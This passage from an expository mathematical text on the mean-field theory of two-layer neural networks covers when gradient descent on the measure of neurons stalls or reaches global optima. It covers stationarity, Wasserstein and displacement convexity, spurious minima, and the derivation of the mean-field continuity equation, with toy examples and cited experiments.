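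$V$ is low for a neuron whose output correlates with the targets. $U$ is high for two neurons with similar outputs, so it makes redundant neurons repel each other. Mei and colleagues use the same expansion for the expected squared error, without the factor of one half. In the toy problem, $V(w)=-|w|$, while $U(w,w')$ equals $|w||w'|$ for two weights of the same sign and 0 for weights of opposite sign. $V$ therefore pushes each neuron away from zero, and only neurons with weights of the same sign repel it.

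The potential combines the two terms:

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta')=-\sum_j\bigl(y_j-f(x_j;\rho)\bigr)\,\sigma(x_j;\theta).$$

It is low where a neuron's output correlates with the network's current errors. For any other measure $\nu$,

$$L(\nu)=L(\rho)+\int\Psi(\theta;\rho)\,(\nu-\rho)(d\theta)+\tfrac12\sum_j\bigl(f(x_j;\nu)-f(x_j;\rho)\bigr)^2,$$

so $\Psi$ gives the first-order change in the loss when we move mass from one place to another. The last term is never negative, which proves linear convexity a second time.

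If the toy network outputs $m_+$ at $+1$ and $m_-$ at $-1$, then $\Psi(w)=-(1-m_+)\,w$ for positive $w$ and $\Psi(w)=-(1-m_-)\,|w|$ for negative $w$.

### Optimality and stationarity

A measure $\rho$ minimises the loss exactly when all its mass lies where $\Psi(\cdot;\rho)$ attains its minimum over the whole parameter space. If some $\theta$ has a lower potential than the average of $\Psi$ over $\rho$, replacing a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\rho$ by mass at $\theta$ changes the loss by $\varepsilon$ times a negative number, plus a term of order $\varepsilon^2$, so $\rho$ was not optimal. If no such $\theta$ exists, the first-order term in the expansion above is non-negative for every $\nu$, and no measure has a lower loss.

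For a network with trainable output weights and no penalty, the condition requires the potential to be zero everywhere, because the potential is proportional to the output weight $a$ and otherwise has no minimum. At an optimum, therefore, no possible neuron has an output that correlates with the remaining errors. Such an optimum may not exist for the expected loss. Wojtowytsch notes that a minimiser exists only if some measure with finite second moment represents the best predictor exactly.

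Gradient descent can stop under a weaker condition. Each neuron moves against the gradient of $\Psi$ at its own position (the next section derives the full equation), and Mei and colleagues prove that the measure stops changing exactly when $\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho)=0$ at every point of the support of $\rho$. A neuron can therefore rest at a local minimum, a saddle or even a maximum of $\Psi$, and the condition doesn't constrain $\Psi$ in regions without neurons.

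The toy problem has such a stopping point. Take a network of any width that averages its neurons, and start every weight between 0 and 1. No neuron responds to the input $-1$, so $m_-=0$. All the weights move right at the same speed, proportional to $1-m_+$, until their average reaches 1. The network then fits the first example perfectly, ignores the second, and has loss $\tfrac12$. The potential is now zero for all $w\ge0$ and equal to $-|w|$ for negative $w$. Mass at any negative weight would lower the loss, and a measure with half its mass at $2$ and half at $-2$ would bring it to zero. But the slope of $\Psi$ is zero wherever there is a neuron, so training has ended. (Weights that start much larger can overshoot zero on their way back and switch sides, which would rescue the run.)

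The stuck measure is the best one available on the positive half-line. Chizat and Bach recall a similar result by Nitanda and Suzuki, who showed that stationary measures are, in some cases, optimal among measures with smaller support.

### Local conservation of mass

Mixing two measures removes mass in one place and creates it in another, whereas gradient descent must move mass through the space in between. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to particles of a gas, whose density can change only by continuous motion. As long as the support stays inside two separate regions, the mass in each region is constant.

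In the toy problem the two regions are the positive and the negative weights. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the neurons starts on the negative side, with both outputs below 1. These neurons move outwards at speed $1-m_-$, so $m_-$ grows at rate $p\,(1-m_-)$ and the error on the second example shrinks like $e^{-pt}$, or not at all if $p=0$. Reducing this error by a given factor takes 50 times as long with $p=0.01$ as with $p=0.5$. With $p=0.01$ the negative weights also end up at $-100$ on average, because so few neurons contribute to $m_-$.

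Wojtowytsch also observes that the flow doesn't smooth a measure, so if training starts with $m$ atoms, it cannot converge to a minimiser with more than $m$ atoms. In the toy problem, for example, a single neuron can't fit both examples, however long it trains.

Training can also get stuck from less artificial starts. Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons to distinguish two Gaussian clouds in 320 dimensions with the same centre but different spreads. They used an activation function that dips before it rises, and drew the initial weights from a Gaussian distribution of one of two widths. One width led to a low risk and the other to a high one. Both runs closely followed the predictions of the infinite-width equation, so the high risk was not due to having too few neurons. The risk is convex in the measure here, as in all the other examples.

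### A downhill direction with zero slope

A convex function can have a stopping point that is not a minimum because of how distance is measured. The Wasserstein distance $W_2(\rho,\nu)$ is the least root-mean-square distance that mass must travel to turn $\rho$ into $\nu$. It is the natural distance for gradient descent, which penalizes the squared displacement of each neuron.

Let $\nu$ have lower loss than $\rho$, and replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\rho$ by $\nu$. By linear convexity, the loss falls by at least $\varepsilon\,\bigl(L(\rho)-L(\nu)\bigr)$. To get there, we can leave $1-\varepsilon$ of the mass in place and carry the rest as we would in turning all of $\rho$ into $\nu$, so

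$$W_2\bigl(\rho,(1-\varepsilon)\rho+\varepsilon\nu\bigr)^2\le\varepsilon\,W_2(\rho,\nu)^2.$$

The distance is thus at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and it is of that order if the mass must cross a gap of fixed width. The improvement per unit of distance is then of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt\varepsilon=\sqrt\varepsilon$, which vanishes as $\varepsilon\to0$.

If all the mass in the toy problem starts at $w=1$ and a fraction $\varepsilon$ moves to $w=-1$, the loss becomes $\tfrac12-\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$ and the measure moves a distance of $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss falls by 0.0099 over a distance of 0.2. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, it falls by about 0.0001 over a distance of 0.02, so the average slope is about ten times smaller.

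Measures with lower loss therefore exist arbitrarily close to the stuck point, so it is not a local minimum in $W_2$. By the same argument, every $W_2$-local minimum is global. Chizat and Bach write that their objective over measures "has many local minima", but this is true only if "local minima" loosely means stationary points, where the flow can stop.

At finite width the toy problem does have a true local minimum. If all $N$ weights equal 1, a small change to each leaves them all positive, and the loss can't fall below $\tfrac12$. The shortest way out, measured in $W_2$, is to move one neuron's weight across zero. This is a distance of only $1/\sqrt N$, since one neuron carries mass $1/N$. So the $W_2$ distance needed to escape the minimum shrinks as the network widens, but that one weight must still move just as far, with no gradient to move it.

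### Displacement convexity

To guarantee that the flow cannot stop early, we need convexity along paths that the flow could follow. The optimal transport of $\rho_0$ onto $\rho_1$, which minimizes the mean squared distance moved, sends mass from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. Moving each bit of mass only a fraction $t$ of the way, to $(1-t)\theta_0+t\theta_1$, gives a measure $\rho_t$, and these measures form the shortest path from $\rho_0$ to $\rho_1$ in $W_2$. A function of measures is displacement convex if it is convex along every such path. Javanmard, Mondelli and Montanari (2019) argue in *Analysis of a Two-Layer Neural Network via Displacement Convexity* that this property, rather than ordinary convexity, controls the global convergence of the flow.

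Suppose the loss is displacement convex and $\rho_*$ is a minimiser. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way along the Wasserstein geodesic from $\rho$ to $\rho_*$ covers a distance of $t\,W_2(\rho,\rho_*)$ and lowers the loss by at least $t\,\bigl(L(\rho)-L(\rho_*)\bigr)$. The downward slope at $\rho$ is therefore at least $\bigl(L(\rho)-L(\rho_*)\bigr)/W_2(\rho,\rho_*)$, which is positive unless $\rho$ is also a minimiser.

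Two-layer networks usually lack displacement convexity. In the toy problem, let $\rho_0$ have all its mass at $1$ and $\rho_1$ all its mass at $-1$. Both have loss $\tfrac12$. Their equal mixture outputs $\tfrac12$ on each example and has loss $\tfrac14$. Halfway along the displacement path, all the mass is at $0$ and the loss is $1$. More generally, the shortest path between two single atoms moves one atom in a straight line to the other, so displacement convexity would require the loss of a one-neuron network to be convex in that neuron's parameters, which is rarely true. E and colleagues call displacement convexity "a property that rarely holds in machine learning", and *Linear convergence of proximal descent schemes on the Wasserstein space* (2024) stresses that the two-layer squared loss lacks it despite being convex along mixtures.

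Repulsion between neurons can also break convexity. Suppose that $U$ depends only on the difference between two neurons' parameters. Javanmard and colleagues place half the mass at $0$ and half at a point $u$, then move the second half in a straight line. The interaction energy changes only through the value of $U$ at the moving point, so it is convex along all such paths only if $U$ is convex. But $U$ measures overlap, which for localised neurons is largest when they coincide and falls to zero as they separate, so $U$ is not convex.

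The same paper has an exception. Its neurons are bumps of width $\delta$ with fixed heights, so that training moves only their centres. Inputs are uniform on a convex region, and the target $f$ is strongly concave. As $\delta\to0$, the network's output at a point becomes the density $\rho$ of bump centres there, and the risk becomes proportional to $\int(f-\rho)^2$. In one dimension we can check each part of this expression:

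- The term $-2\int f\rho$ is displacement convex because mass moves in straight lines and $-f$ is convex along them.
- The term $\int\rho^2$ is a sum over small parcels of mass. A parcel of mass $m$ and length $\ell$ contributes $m^2/\ell$. Its length changes linearly along the path, and $1/\ell$ is a convex function of $\ell$.

If the concavity of $f$ is at least $\alpha$, the limiting risk falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha t}$. In simulations with 200 bumps in one dimension, stochastic gradient descent followed the predicted curve and then levelled off at a small error, which was lower for narrower bumps. Javanmard and colleagues could not bound the error at practical values of $N$ and $\delta$, and the risk is not displacement convex when $\delta$ is positive. They proved that displacement convexity can make training converge, but in a setting far from ordinary ReLU networks.

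### How much is lost at finite width

The minimum over all measures is a useful benchmark only if networks of moderate width can come near it, and Mei and colleagues prove that they can. Let $R$ be the expected squared error, so that $U(\theta,\theta)$ is the mean squared output of a single neuron. If some optimal measure $\rho_*$ satisfies $\int U(\theta,\theta)\,\rho_*(d\theta)\le K$, then the best risk with $N$ neurons exceeds the best risk over all measures by at most $K/N$.

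The proof applies the sampling argument of the previous section to the risk of $N$ neurons drawn from $\rho_*$. In the double sum over pairs of neurons, the $N$ diagonal terms average $\int U(\theta,\theta)\,d\rho_*$ instead of $\iint U\,d\rho_*d\rho_*$, so the expected risk is

$$R(\rho_*)+\frac1N\Bigl(\int U(\theta,\theta)\,\rho_*(d\theta)-\iint U\,d\rho_*\,d\rho_*\Bigr)\le R(\rho_*)+\frac KN .$$

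The target need not have an integral form, because the comparison is with the best measure and not with the target.

In the toy problem, the best choice of $\rho_*$ gives $K=2$, so the bound is $2/N$. The true gap is $\tfrac12$ for one neuron and zero for two or more. The result shows that a good network of width $N$ exists, but not that gradient descent finds one.

### Spurious local minima in small ReLU networks

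A local minimum is spurious if it is not global. Datasets that produce many spurious minima have long been easy to construct, even for a single neuron. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) asked whether such minima also appear when the problem is as favourable as possible. In their setting, the inputs are Gaussian, the loss is the expected squared error, and the targets come from a "teacher" network that sums $k$ ReLU neurons with perpendicular unit weight vectors. A "student" network of the same form with $n=k$ neurons can match the teacher exactly.

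Spurious minima still exist for every $k$ from 6 to 20, as Safran and Shamir showed with a computer-assisted proof. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero at a point where the loss was well above zero and curved upwards in every direction. They then bounded the third derivatives, using arithmetic with guaranteed precision, to show that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around that point than at the point itself, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. The result also holds for nearly all teachers with random weight vectors in high dimension, because such vectors are almost perpendicular.

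They also ran gradient descent 1,000 times from random starting weights for each pair of sizes up to 20. With $n=k$, many runs ended in spurious minima, and the proportion tended to grow with the size of the network. With one extra neuron, far fewer did. With two or more, no run ended in a spurious minimum, though Safran and Shamir caution that such minima might exist at larger sizes.

The potential $\Psi$ suggests one reason why extra neurons help. Suppose two neurons share the same parameters $\theta$, and one moves by $h$ while the other moves by $-h$. Their first-order effects on the output cancel, and to second order the loss changes by $h^\top\nabla^2\Psi(\theta)\,h/N$. If $\Psi$ curves downwards in some direction, the pair can lower the loss by separating along it. A single neuron moving by $h$ changes the output to first order, which adds a positive quadratic term to the loss that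 can outweigh the downward curvature. A local minimum of the original network can therefore become a saddle when its neurons are duplicated.

If a network is at a stationary point, copying every neuron ten times leaves the measure unchanged, so the gradient of $\Psi$ still vanishes on its support and the wider network is stationary too. Arbitrarily wide networks therefore have every bad stationary point that narrow ones have. Extra width can only make these points easier to leave or make training less likely to reach them.

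### Valleys in wide networks

The spurious valley is a broader notion of a trap. For a given level $c$, it is a connected component of the set of weights with loss at most $c$, where the component contains no global minimum. Every path from the valley to a global minimum must therefore climb above $c$. If there are no spurious valleys, every starting point has a continuous path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

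Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, prove that a two-layer network with trainable output weights has no spurious valleys in its training loss if it has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The activation can be any continuous function and the loss any convex one. We can construct the path as follows:

1. List each hidden neuron's outputs on the $n$ training examples as a vector of $n$ numbers. All conceivable neurons together span a space of dimension at most $n$.
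2. If the present neurons already span this space, some choice of output weights is globally optimal. Move the output weights to it in a straight line. The loss is convex along the line and ends at its minimum, so it never rises.
3. If they do not span it, their vectors are linearly dependent, because there are at least $n$ of them. One neuron is then a combination of the others. Shift its output weight onto them, which leaves the network's outputs on the training data unchanged.
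4. The freed neuron now has output weight zero, so its hidden weights can move anywhere at no cost. Move them to a place that adds a new dimension to the span, and repeat.

This result is about memorising a training set, and Venturi and colleagues warn that the argument bypasses the geometry that matters for the expected loss. For any number of ReLU or sigmoid neurons and at least two input dimensions, they construct a data distribution for which the expected loss has arbitrarily deep valleys. The distribution is chosen after the width, so this does not contradict the convexity of the infinite-width limit. If the distribution is fixed and the hidden weights are random, then with high probability a path of non-increasing loss leads to within $\lambda$ of the lowest possible risk once the width is of order $1/\lambda$, up to logarithmic factors. This path also changes only the output weights.

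Gradient descent can fail to reach a global minimum even when the landscape has no spurious valleys. In the toy problem with two or more neurons, one can leave the stuck point by lowering one weight from 1 to 0 while raising the others to keep the average weight at 1. The loss stays at $\tfrac12$. Lowering that same weight further to $-N$ then reduces the loss steadily to zero. The loss never rises along this path, but gradient descent doesn't take the first step because the gradient at the stuck point is zero. Training can also be slow on a good landscape. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, cite deep linear networks, where every local minimum can be global and yet gradient descent can take time exponential in the depth.

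### Paths between trained networks

The two kinds of path between measures also matter for mode connectivity, because they correspond to two ways of connecting a trained network $A$ to a trained network $B$, both of width $N$.

A mixture path needs twice the width, because one network of width $2N$ must hold all the neurons of $A$ and $B$. As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the output weights from $A$ are multiplied by $2(1-t)$ and those from $B$ by $2t$. The output is $(1-t)f_A+tf_B$, so the loss never exceeds the larger of the two original losses.

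A displacement path stays at width $N$ because, when both measures consist of $N$ equal atoms, the optimal transport plan can pair the neurons one to one. The shortest path in $W_2$ is then a straight line in weight space, after permuting the neurons of $B$ to match those of $A$ as closely as possible. In the toy problem, this permutation turns $(-1,1)$ into $(1,-1)$, so the two networks coincide and the path no longer crosses the barrier at $(0,0)$.

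Displacement convexity fails for trained networks in general, so low loss along the matched line is not guaranteed. A better argument applies to very wide networks. If two runs start from independent draws of the same distribution and both stay close to the same infinite-width limit, their measures are close. After matching, corresponding neurons nearly coincide, and the line between the networks is short. But the networks must be very wide for this to hold, because two independent samples of $N$ points in $D$ dimensions, with $D$ large, typically lie about $N^{-1/D}$ apart in $W_2$. Halving that distance takes about $2^D$ times as many neurons. The argument therefore supports connectivity up to permutation in the infinite-width limit but is weak evidence for it at ordinary widths.

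### Does convexity explain why training works?

A recurring claim is that wide networks train well because their loss is convex in the measure. Medeiros (2026) gives a recent example in an appendix to *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, which considers infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks without thresholds. The squared loss is convex in the measure and a certain conserved quantity is linear in it, so Medeiros concludes that every local minimum of the loss, at a fixed value of that quantity, is global. The only gap Medeiros then names is the passage from infinite to finite width.

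This is sound as a statement about minima if "local" refers to $W_2$, but it implies little about training. The toy problem meets all of the appendix's assumptions once each neuron has a trainable output weight. Even then, if every hidden weight is positive and the network fits the first example, all the gradients are still zero and the loss is still $\tfrac12$ at any width, including infinite width.

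A more general argument also shows that convexity in the measure can't be enough. Any function $g(\theta)$, however many bad local minima it has, can be replaced by its average $\int g(\theta)\,\rho(d\theta)$, which is linear in $\rho$ and hence convex. The minimum of this average over probability measures equals the minimum of $g$. Gradient descent on the measure moves every particle downhill on $g$ independently of the others, so each one can end in its own local minimum. The convex problem, for which $\Psi=g$, is therefore no easier than the original.

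What convexity does supply is a test for global optimality. The expansion of $L$ implies that, for any measure $\rho$,

$$L(\rho)-\inf_\nu L(\nu)\;\le\;\int\Psi(\theta;\rho)\,\rho(d\theta)-\inf_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho),$$

which bounds the distance from the optimum whenever $\Psi$ is bounded below, for instance because the weights are confined to a bounded region. The bound involves the lowest value of $\Psi$ over all parameters, and finding that value can be computationally hard in high dimension. The test also shows what a convergence proof has to establish: whenever $\Psi$ is lower somewhere else, some neurons must already be in a position to get there.

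Whether training reaches a global minimum depends on the initial distribution and the shape of the neurons. Displacement convexity is one sufficient condition, but Chizat and Bach obtain global optimality without it, using suitably spread-out initial weights and the way a neuron's output scales with its parameters. Petit and colleagues extend this result to more activation functions, but they still have to assume that the flow converges in $W_2$ to prove that its limit is a global minimum. They write that a general theory for finite nonlinear networks "remains elusive".

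## How does gradient descent move the measure?

During training, each neuron moves downhill on the potential $\Psi$, and the neurons' combined movement changes $\Psi$. These two facts give a partial differential equation for the measure on weights, called the mean-field equation, which does not contain the number of neurons.

### From one neuron's update to an equation for the measure

The slope of the loss $L$ with respect to the parameters of neuron $i$ is

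$$\nabla_{\theta_i}L=-\frac1N\sum_j\bigl(y_j-f(x_j)\bigr)\nabla_\theta\sigma(x_j;\theta_i)=\frac1N\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta_i;\rho_N).$$

The factor $1/N$ is there because one neuron has little influence on an average over $N$ of them. Mean-field scaling compensates with a step size proportional to $N$, so that each neuron moves a distance that does not shrink as the network widens. In the limit of small steps, every neuron then follows the same rule:

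$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=-\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta_i;\rho_N).$$

The other neurons affect a neuron's motion only through the output $f$ inside $\Psi$. Two neurons that start at the same point therefore stay together, and if each neuron has a single parameter, no neuron overtakes another.

To replace these $N$ equations by one, take any smooth function $\chi$ of a neuron's parameters and follow its average over the network. For example, $\chi$ could be close to 1 inside some region and close to 0 outside, so that its average is roughly the fraction of neurons in the region. By the chain rule,

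$$\frac{d}{dt}\int\chi\,d\rho_N=\frac1N\sum_i\nabla\chi(\theta_i)\cdot\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=-\int\nabla\chi\cdot\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho_N)\,\rho_N(d\theta).$$

The individual neurons have dropped out, and only the measure remains. If the measure has a density, integrating by parts moves the derivative off $\chi$. Since $\chi$ was arbitrary, the result is

$$\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\cdot\bigl(\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\bigr).$$

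This is the continuity equation of fluid mechanics, with velocity $-\nabla_\theta\Psi$, and it expresses the local conservation of mass from the previous section. The velocity field changes with the distribution of mass, because $\Psi$ depends on $\rho_t$.

This derivation, which follows Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, did not require $N$ to be large, so a network of any width under exact gradient flow solves the equation exactly (in the form with $\chi$), starting from $N$ atoms. The infinitely wide network solves the same equation but starts from $\rho_0$, the distribution from which the random initial weights were drawn. As $N$ grows, the distribution of the atoms approaches $\rho_0$ by the law of large numbers. If the solution depends continuously on its starting point, the two solutions also converge to each other on any fixed time interval.

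Stochastic gradient descent adds noise, but small steps average it out. With step size $s$, a short time $\delta$ contains $\delta/s$ steps, during which the neurons hardly move. Each neuron's displacement is $s$ times a sum of $\delta/s$ nearly independent random gradients. The mean of this displacement is $\delta$ times the expected gradient, and its standard deviation is of order $s\sqrt{\delta/s}=\sqrt{s\delta}$, which goes to zero as $s$ does. Mei and colleagues assume a fresh example at every step, so the sum over examples in $\Psi$ becomes an expectation over the data distribution, and training reduces the risk instead of the training loss.

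### How the loss and the output change

Moving each neuron at velocity $-\nabla_\theta\Psi$ changes the loss at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\int|\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)|^2\,\rho_t(d\theta),$$

so the loss never rises, and it stops falling only at the stationary measures of the previous section.

Choosing $\chi(\theta)=\sigma(x;\theta)$ in the derivation gives an equation for the network's output at an input $x$:

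$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\sum_jK_t(x,x_j)\bigl(y_j-f_t(x_j)\bigr),\qquad K_t(x,x')=\int\nabla_\theta\sigma(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\sigma(x';\theta)\,\rho_t(d\theta).$$

The kernel $K_t(x,x_j)$ measures how strongly an error on example $j$ changes the output at $x$. In the toy problem of the previous section, $K_t(-1,-1)$ is the fraction $p$ of neurons with negative weights, so the error at $x=-1$ shrinks like $e^{-pt}$. If the kernel stayed constant, the outputs would obey a linear equation, but in a mean-field network it generally changes because the neurons move.

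### Steepest descent in Wasserstein distance

A small step of ordinary gradient descent on a function $g$, starting from $\theta_t$, approximately minimises $g(\theta)+|\theta-\theta_t|^2/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the step size. The quadratic term penalises distance, and the choice of distance determines which direction counts as steepest. The mean-field equation has the same structure, with the squared Wasserstein distance as the penalty:

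$$\rho_{t+\tau}\approx\arg\min_\rho\Bigl\{L(\rho)+\frac{1}{2\tau}W_2(\rho,\rho_t)^2\Bigr\}.$$

This small-step form goes back to Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998), and it makes the equation a Wasserstein gradient flow. Chewi and colleagues introduce the underlying transport problem with Monge's 1781 question of how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort. Here the pile is the present measure and the ditch is the next one. The sand at one point can go to several destinations, since otherwise an atom could never split.

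We can recover the velocity from the small-step form. If the mass at $\theta$ moves by a small amount $v(\theta)$, the loss changes to first order by $\int\nabla_\theta\Psi\cdot v\,d\rho_t$, and the penalty is $\frac1{2\tau}\int|v|^2\,d\rho_t$. We can minimise the sum separately at each $\theta$, which gives $v=-\tau\nabla_\theta\Psi$. Dividing by the step size $\tau$ gives the neurons' velocity, $-\nabla_\theta\Psi$.

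The toy problem also shows why small steps leave the flow stuck. When all the mass is at $w=1$, the network fits one example and ignores the other. Moving a small amount of mass from $1$ to $-s$ lowers the loss by at most $s$ per unit of mass, while the penalty is $(1+s)^2/(2\tau)$ per unit, which is at least $2s/\tau$. If $\tau$ is below 2, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the best next measure is the current one. Mass can jump across the gap only if $\tau$ is above 2.

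### What the equation simplifies

If the solution of the mean-field equation comes close to the optimum at time $T$, stochastic gradient descent with step size $s$ gets there after about $T/s$ steps in any network that is wide enough. Mei and colleagues show that the approximation is good when $s$ is much smaller than $1/D$ and the number of neurons $N$ is much larger than $D$, where $D$ is the number of parameters per neuron. If $T$ doesn't grow with $D$, the number of examples needed is therefore proportional to $D$ and doesn't increase with $N$, although the network has $ND$ parameters.

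The order of the neurons disappears too, since the measure does not record it.

Symmetry can simplify how the measure evolves. If rotating the inputs leaves the data distribution unchanged, then rotating every hidden weight vector in a solution gives another solution. If the initial measure is also unchanged by rotation, both solutions start from the same measure, so by uniqueness they are the same. The measure therefore stays symmetric throughout training, and only the distribution of the lengths $|w|$ remains to be found. This argument doesn't apply directly to a finite network, because no finite set of nonzero weight vectors is unchanged by every rotation.

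### Two Gaussian clouds

The original tests of the equation use this reduction. In the first, Mei and colleagues draw inputs with label $+1$ from a Gaussian with standard deviation $1+\Delta$ in every direction, and inputs with label $-1$ from one with standard deviation $1-\Delta$. Both Gaussians are centred at the origin, so no linear function separates the two classes. The neurons have no thresholds or output weights. Their activation is $-2.5$ for arguments up to $0.5$, rises linearly to $7.5$ at $1.5$, and stays constant beyond that.

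For a neuron of length $r=|w|$, the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $(1\pm\Delta)r$. Let $q_+(r)$ and $q_-(r)$ be the neuron's average outputs on the two classes. When the directions of the weight vectors are uniform and $d$ is very large, the network's output is almost the same for every input in a class, and the risk becomes

$$\frac12\Bigl(1-\int q_+(r)\,\bar\rho(dr)\Bigr)^2+\frac12\Bigl(1+\int q_-(r)\,\bar\rho(dr)\Bigr)^2,$$

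where $\bar\rho$ is the distribution of lengths. A high-dimensional problem has become one with two averages to fit and one number per neuron, much like the toy problem.

Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons on inputs with $d=40$ and $\Delta=0.8$, starting from weight vectors of length about 0.8 and taking 10 million steps of size $10^{-6}$. Histograms of the 800 lengths after 1,000, 4 million and 10 million steps closely matched the solution of the one-dimensional equation. The researchers computed that solution with $d=\infty$ and 400 atoms, pooling 100 runs from random starts. The comparison is a good test of the reduction to one dimension and of the claim that the noise averages out, but a less direct test of infinite width, because the theoretical curve also came from a finite set of particles.

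With $\Delta=0.2$, the lengths stay so close together that a single atom reproduces the fall in risk, but with $\Delta=0.8$ they spread out. This fits a separate calculation showing that, in infinite dimension, the best possible measure gives all neurons the same length only for $\Delta$ up to about 0.47.

For this problem, Mei and colleagues also proved that stochastic gradient descent comes within any chosen margin of the best risk if $d$ is large enough and $N$ is at least a constant times $d$. The number of examples needed is proportional to $d$ and does not depend on $N$. The initial lengths must have a bounded density, and the initial risk must be lower than that of a network that always outputs zero. The proof does not give the constants or show how the training time depends on the margin.

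### Plateaus in a variable selection problem

The second test is closer to ordinary practice. The inputs have 320 dimensions, but the two classes differ in spread along only 60 of them. Each of the 800 ReLU neurons has a trainable output weight, which starts at $1$, and a trainable threshold, which starts at $-1$. By symmetry, four numbers describe each neuron: its output weight, its threshold, the length of its weight vector's component in the 60 relevant dimensions, and the length of the component in the other 260.

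For each of three values of $\Delta$, the risk stayed nearly flat for long periods before it became very small. The four-dimensional equation, again solved with 400 atoms and infinite $d$, reproduced these plateaus. It also matched the average output weight, threshold and relevant length well up to about a million steps. Each comparison uses a single training run.

A plateau may occur partly because the initial outputs on the two classes are nearly equal. With $\Delta=0.6$, the infinite-dimensional formula gives an average output of 1.06 on the first class and 1.03 on the second, for a risk of about 2.06. Lowering both outputs to zero reduces the risk to 1, and small changes in the output weights and thresholds can quickly achieve most of this reduction. Reducing the risk further requires the difference between the two outputs to grow from 0.03 toward 2.

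### A failure designed from the equation

Mei and colleagues used the same theory to construct the failure mentioned in the previous section. They looked for an activation that would make the measure with all its mass at $w=0$ a stable stationary point. A network with all its weights at zero gives the same output for every input, so it can't classify anything.

In one example, the activation equals $-2.5$ for negative arguments, falls to $-4$ at $0.5$, and then rises to $7.5$ at $1.5$. With every weight at zero, the network outputs $-2.5$ on all inputs, which is too low for both classes. Raising a neuron's output would reduce the error, but lengthening its weight vector slightly lowers its average output because of the dip in the activation. Gradient descent therefore pushes short weight vectors back towards zero. Longer vectors reach the rising part of the activation, so gradient descent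 pushes them outwards.

With $\Delta=0.5$ and neurons of equal length, the functions $q_+$ and $q_-$ put the dividing line at a length of about 0.2. Mei and colleagues started one run at lengths near 0.1 and another near 0.4. In the first run, the weight vectors shrank almost to zero and the risk stayed high, while the second run reached a low risk. Here the equation explains which starting points fail.

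### What the other 2018 papers established

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derived the equation for exact gradient descent and then for the stochastic version. They call their arguments formal but say they are confident that rigorous proofs are possible.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos studied stochastic gradient descent in which each step moves a neuron by an amount of order $1/N$, and examined the network after $Nt$ steps. They proved that as $N$ grows, the random empirical measure converges to the deterministic solution of the mean-field equation over any fixed time interval.

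The two rigorous results have different assumptions. Mei and colleagues require each neuron's contribution to the output and the gradients of the potentials $V$ and $U$ to be bounded. This rules out unbounded output weights, because the slope with respect to a hidden weight is proportional to the output weight. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos avoid this restriction by proving that the weights stay bounded on average during any fixed training time. They still need a bounded, twice differentiable activation, so neither theorem covers the ReLU. The variable selection experiment worked even though neither theorem applies to it.

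Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also trained networks with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 hidden neurons on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The histograms of the output weights were nearly identical for the three largest networks. This is evidence that the measure converges as width grows on real data, but they did not compare the histograms with a solution of the equation.

### Learning in stages

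In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2024), Berthier, Montanari and Zhou use the equation to explain plateaus. They consider targets $y=g(u_*\cdot x)$, where $x$ is Gaussian and $u_*$ is an unknown direction. The network must learn both $u_*$ and $g$. Its hidden weight vectors $u$ have length 1, it has no thresholds, and the learning rate of its output weights is $1/\varepsilon$ times that of its hidden weights, with $\varepsilon$ small.

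The data look the same after any rotation about the axis $u_*$, so two numbers per neuron are enough: the output weight $a$ and the cosine $c=u\cdot u_*$. In high dimension, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $u_*$, so every $c$ starts near zero. We can expand $g$ and the activation $\varphi$ in Hermite polynomials, a sequence of polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on that are mutually uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. If the coefficients are $g_k$ and $\varphi_k$, half the expected squared error becomes

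$$\frac12\sum_{k\ge0}\Bigl(g_k-\varphi_k\int a\,c^k\,d\rho\Bigr)^2.$$

At $c=0$, the network can fit only the constant term, and the output weights do so in a time of order $\varepsilon$ (up to logarithms). Near $c=0$, the linear term then drives the neurons according to

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{da}{dt}\approx\varphi_1g_1\,c,\qquad\frac{dc}{dt}\approx\varphi_1g_1\,a .$$

Here $a$ stands for the output weight's deviation from the average, since the average must stay at the value that fits the constant. Both quantities grow like $e^{\lambda t}$ with $\lambda=|\varphi_1g_1|/\sqrt\varepsilon$, and $c$ remains smaller than $a$ by a factor of about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The average of $ac$ therefore starts to grow from a size of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, at twice the rate $\lambda$, and becomes large enough to fit the linear term at about

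$$t=\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{4\,|\varphi_1g_1|}\,\log\frac1\varepsilon .$$

The growth is exponential, so the risk hardly changes for most of this time and then drops abruptly. During the plateau, the neurons turn towards $u_*$ but are not yet aligned enough to affect the output.

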